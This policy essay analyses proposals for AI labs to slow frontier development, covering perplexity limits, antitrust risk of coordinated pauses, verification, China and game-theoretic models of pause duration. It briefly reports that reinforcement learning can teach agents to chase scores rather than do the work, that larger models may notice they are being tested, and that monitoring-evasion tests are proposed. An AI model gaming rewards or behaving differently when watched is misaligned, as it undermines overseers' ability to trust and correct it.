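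One possible answer is Pachocki's view that pretraining gives a model its potential and later training brings it out. GPT-4.5 had little of the later training that made o3 strong, and might have been stronger still with it. If he is right, a limit on perplexity would restrict a model's potential, which is useful if someone might steal the model or train it further. But it would not restrict how much ability a developer gets out of a model already within the limit.

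Developers would have a strong incentive to exploit that gap. A cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that badly designed tasks at that stage can teach agents to chase scores instead of doing the work. He also reports that Anthropic's larger models score better on automated alignment tests. Fable 5.2 scores 2.67 and the small Haiku 5.5 scores 3.19, where lower is better. A rule that kept models small might therefore make them behave worse, although larger models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested.

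Comparing developers would be difficult even if they all meant well. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.80, the second has 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Measuring uncertainty per character fixes this, but the choice of test text would still matter, since a developer that trains heavily on code will do better on code. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raised the same two concerns, the neglect of later training and the differences between developers, but still thought the measure was highly useful alongside others.

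Kaplan would combine benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, checks on how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside each company. This combination is harder to game than a single number but leaves more to argue about. OpenAI's plan doesn't define the milestone for passing the first limit or name anyone to verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

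*Racing to the Precipice* suggests a further risk in publishing such figures. OpenAI acknowledges that its perplexity curve shows competitors more clearly where it stands, and in the paper's game that knowledge makes a developer with a narrow lead less careful. But an agreement can't work without the same knowledge, because nobody can enforce a limit on an ability they can't observe. Sharing this information is therefore safer alongside an agreed limit than before one exists.

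### Would it be a cartel?

An agreement among competitors to delay their products looks a lot like what American competition law forbids. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Safety may not work as a defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

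The legal risk depends on how developers coordinate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop work on it and other developers should stop work on similar models. They described four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. Felstead sees little legal risk here, but also little effect.
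- Developers sign an agreement to pause. This carries the greatest legal risk.
- Each developer contracts with the same auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output.
- The law requires the pause. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the problem largely disappears.

Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause effective, but they would also prove that an illegal agreement exists. Amodei recognises that some forms of coordination would need government support.

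Critics also object that slowing down would benefit the companies already in front. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that only rich, established developers could afford to comply with the new rules, and notes that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of the case for regulation but doesn't want that regulation designed by the company that is winning the race.

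The objection is a good argument for public rules and for evaluators whom the developers neither choose nor pay, but a weaker one against any slowdown. Anthropic may benefit from a rule that also reduces risk, and limits at the frontier would most affect the companies closest to it.

### Checking that a rival has really slowed down

As Tech Trenches complains, outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's six-week delay because they never saw the original training schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, listing it as a risk to investors. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real, but the prospectus gave no dates that an outsider could check. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait.

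OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. Under that uncertainty, even well-intentioned developers may not stay cautious for long. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the situation to that of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

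Evaluators inside the companies could check training logs and see which models the researchers use. They could do little about a developer that refused to admit them or one in a country outside the agreement.

### China

A slowdown limited to American companies would give Chinese developers time to catch up, which is why Leavy (2026) called the plan a gift to China in the title of his article. To counter this, Amodei proposes to keep restricting exports of advanced chips while the American companies slow down. Those restrictions make the third step of his plan harder. Romero reported that China's state-run Global Times described the September essay as an attempt to contain China and shut it out of decisions about AI.

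The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei relies too heavily on the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead. The group proposes that American developers pause their research as soon as possible to show China they are serious, and resume slowly if negotiations fail.

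*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions whether a lead in models matters as much as either side assumes. Military and economic power also depend on factories, energy, minerals and allies, and a few months' advantage on a benchmark doesn't obviously lead to domination. In the game's terms, Bauschard argues that e is lower than governments think. If he is right, both countries would have more room for caution.

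### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tries to quantify an agreement between two countries, using the scenario in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. For both figures to hold, 81% of the follower's initial progress must come from what it learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower gets closer.

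In this scenario, computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats later will have more of it. The follower's catch-up time, which is the clock in the title, falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, although its visible distance from the leader hasn't changed.

Gan then asks whether inspections could prevent cheating. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability *p* of getting caught satisfies

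1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) = 2.5

which gives *p* = 32%. Inspectors don't need to be certain of catching a cheat. They do need to catch it before it draws level, so as the catch-up time falls they have to look harder, and each country will pay only so much for that. At Gan's assumed cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If inspections cost half as much, it lasts at least 31.8 months. If they cost twice as much, the two sides never sign.

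If both countries commit to the same programme of verified safety research during the pause, cooperation becomes more valuable, so the agreement lasts longer and the limit moves to 25.5 months.

These figures are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs. A country that cheats at the 32% threshold still has a 68% chance of getting away with it, which may be more risk than a government will accept. The direction of the results is more useful than the dates. Growing computing power makes a long pause harder to police, and cheaper inspections make it easier.

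Slowing only one side can backfire in the same scenario. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader's researchers use an older model, the same kind of rule as Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. Without a rival, the rule cuts the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. With a less careful follower, it raises the total risk from 80% to 87%, because the follower catches up just when both have their most dangerous models. A 12-month pause by the leader, used for safety research, lowers the total risk to 29% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but the risk is 94% if it can't.

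### If leads don't last

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues instead that because followers catch up so quickly, governments that drop safety rules to win the race gain only a short-lived lead, while the damage to safety may be permanent. Abiri's main figure comes from user ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), where the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% between January 2024 and February 2025.

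That measure makes the gap look smaller than other measures do, because voters compare short answers. On general ability, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still four to six months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026. Abiri's argument doesn't depend on the gap being 2%, because a lead of four to six months is also temporary. A country that gave up its safety rules to gain one more month would soon lose that month and still be without the rules.

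The weak point in Abiri's argument is the assumption that a temporary lead can't become permanent. Abiri wrote before AI was doing much of the developers' research. If a few months' advantage ever let one country stay ahead permanently, speed would be worth far more, though the record since GPT-4 contains no such case.

Abiri and Gan agree that leads are short. Abiri argues that racing gains a country little, while Gan argues that a country that stops alone will soon lose its place. Both can be true, so a country may gain little by winning the race and still find it hard to leave.

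### Are close rivals more likely to agree?

Slowing down alone does more harm to a developer's position when the race is close. A developer with a seven-week lead loses almost all of it by delaying its next model six weeks, while one with a year's lead would keep most of it. If both rivals delay by six weeks, neither loses its place. Developers that are nearly level therefore have the most to gain from an agreement to slow down, compared with what they could safely do alone.

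They also have the most trouble enforcing an agreement. In Gan's scenario, the agreement weakens quickly when a follower depends less on the leader and more on its own research, though it is still six months behind.

| Share of follower's initial progress learned from the leader | Time to catch a leader that stops | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
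| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| None, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months | Never starts |

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the pairs in the bottom rows more than the pair in the top one. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 too soon after Mythos Preview to have copied it, whereas developers that trail by months can learn more from the leaders. By this reasoning, the two closest rivals would need cheaper and faster inspections than a leader and a distant follower would. In Gan's example, halving the cost of inspections lets even the pair in the bottom row start an agreement.

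Equal stakes help an agreement last, the opposite of the effect of equal ability. In Gan's game, the side that expects the smaller share of the benefits from an open race gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader would get 55% of the benefits instead of half, the agreement ends in month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. Rivals that expect to share the market fairly evenly should therefore reach an agreement more easily than rivals where one expects to dominate.

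The temptation to cheat on an agreement depends on how much a developer would gain from a small secret advance. If two developers are level, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead. In Gan's game, no amount of inspection could prevent cheating if a momentary lead were enough to win everything. If a cheat needed 12 months' worth of progress to gain a decisive advantage, the agreement could last about a year. So far, a lead of a few weeks has brought AI developers extra sales and little more, which favours an agreement. That could change if AI research becomes largely automatic, so developers would find it easier to agree before then than after.

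OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, also have to consider the developers behind them. Google took 176 days to reach Mythos Preview's level on a command-line coding test, and the best open-weight models were four to six months behind in general ability. If both leaders waited 60 to 90 days, these followers would get closer but probably not catch up. The slowdown of a year or two that Amodei hopes for would give several of them time to overtake the leaders, even if catching up took twice as long as their present lag suggests. A slowdown that long would therefore have to include Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers from the start.
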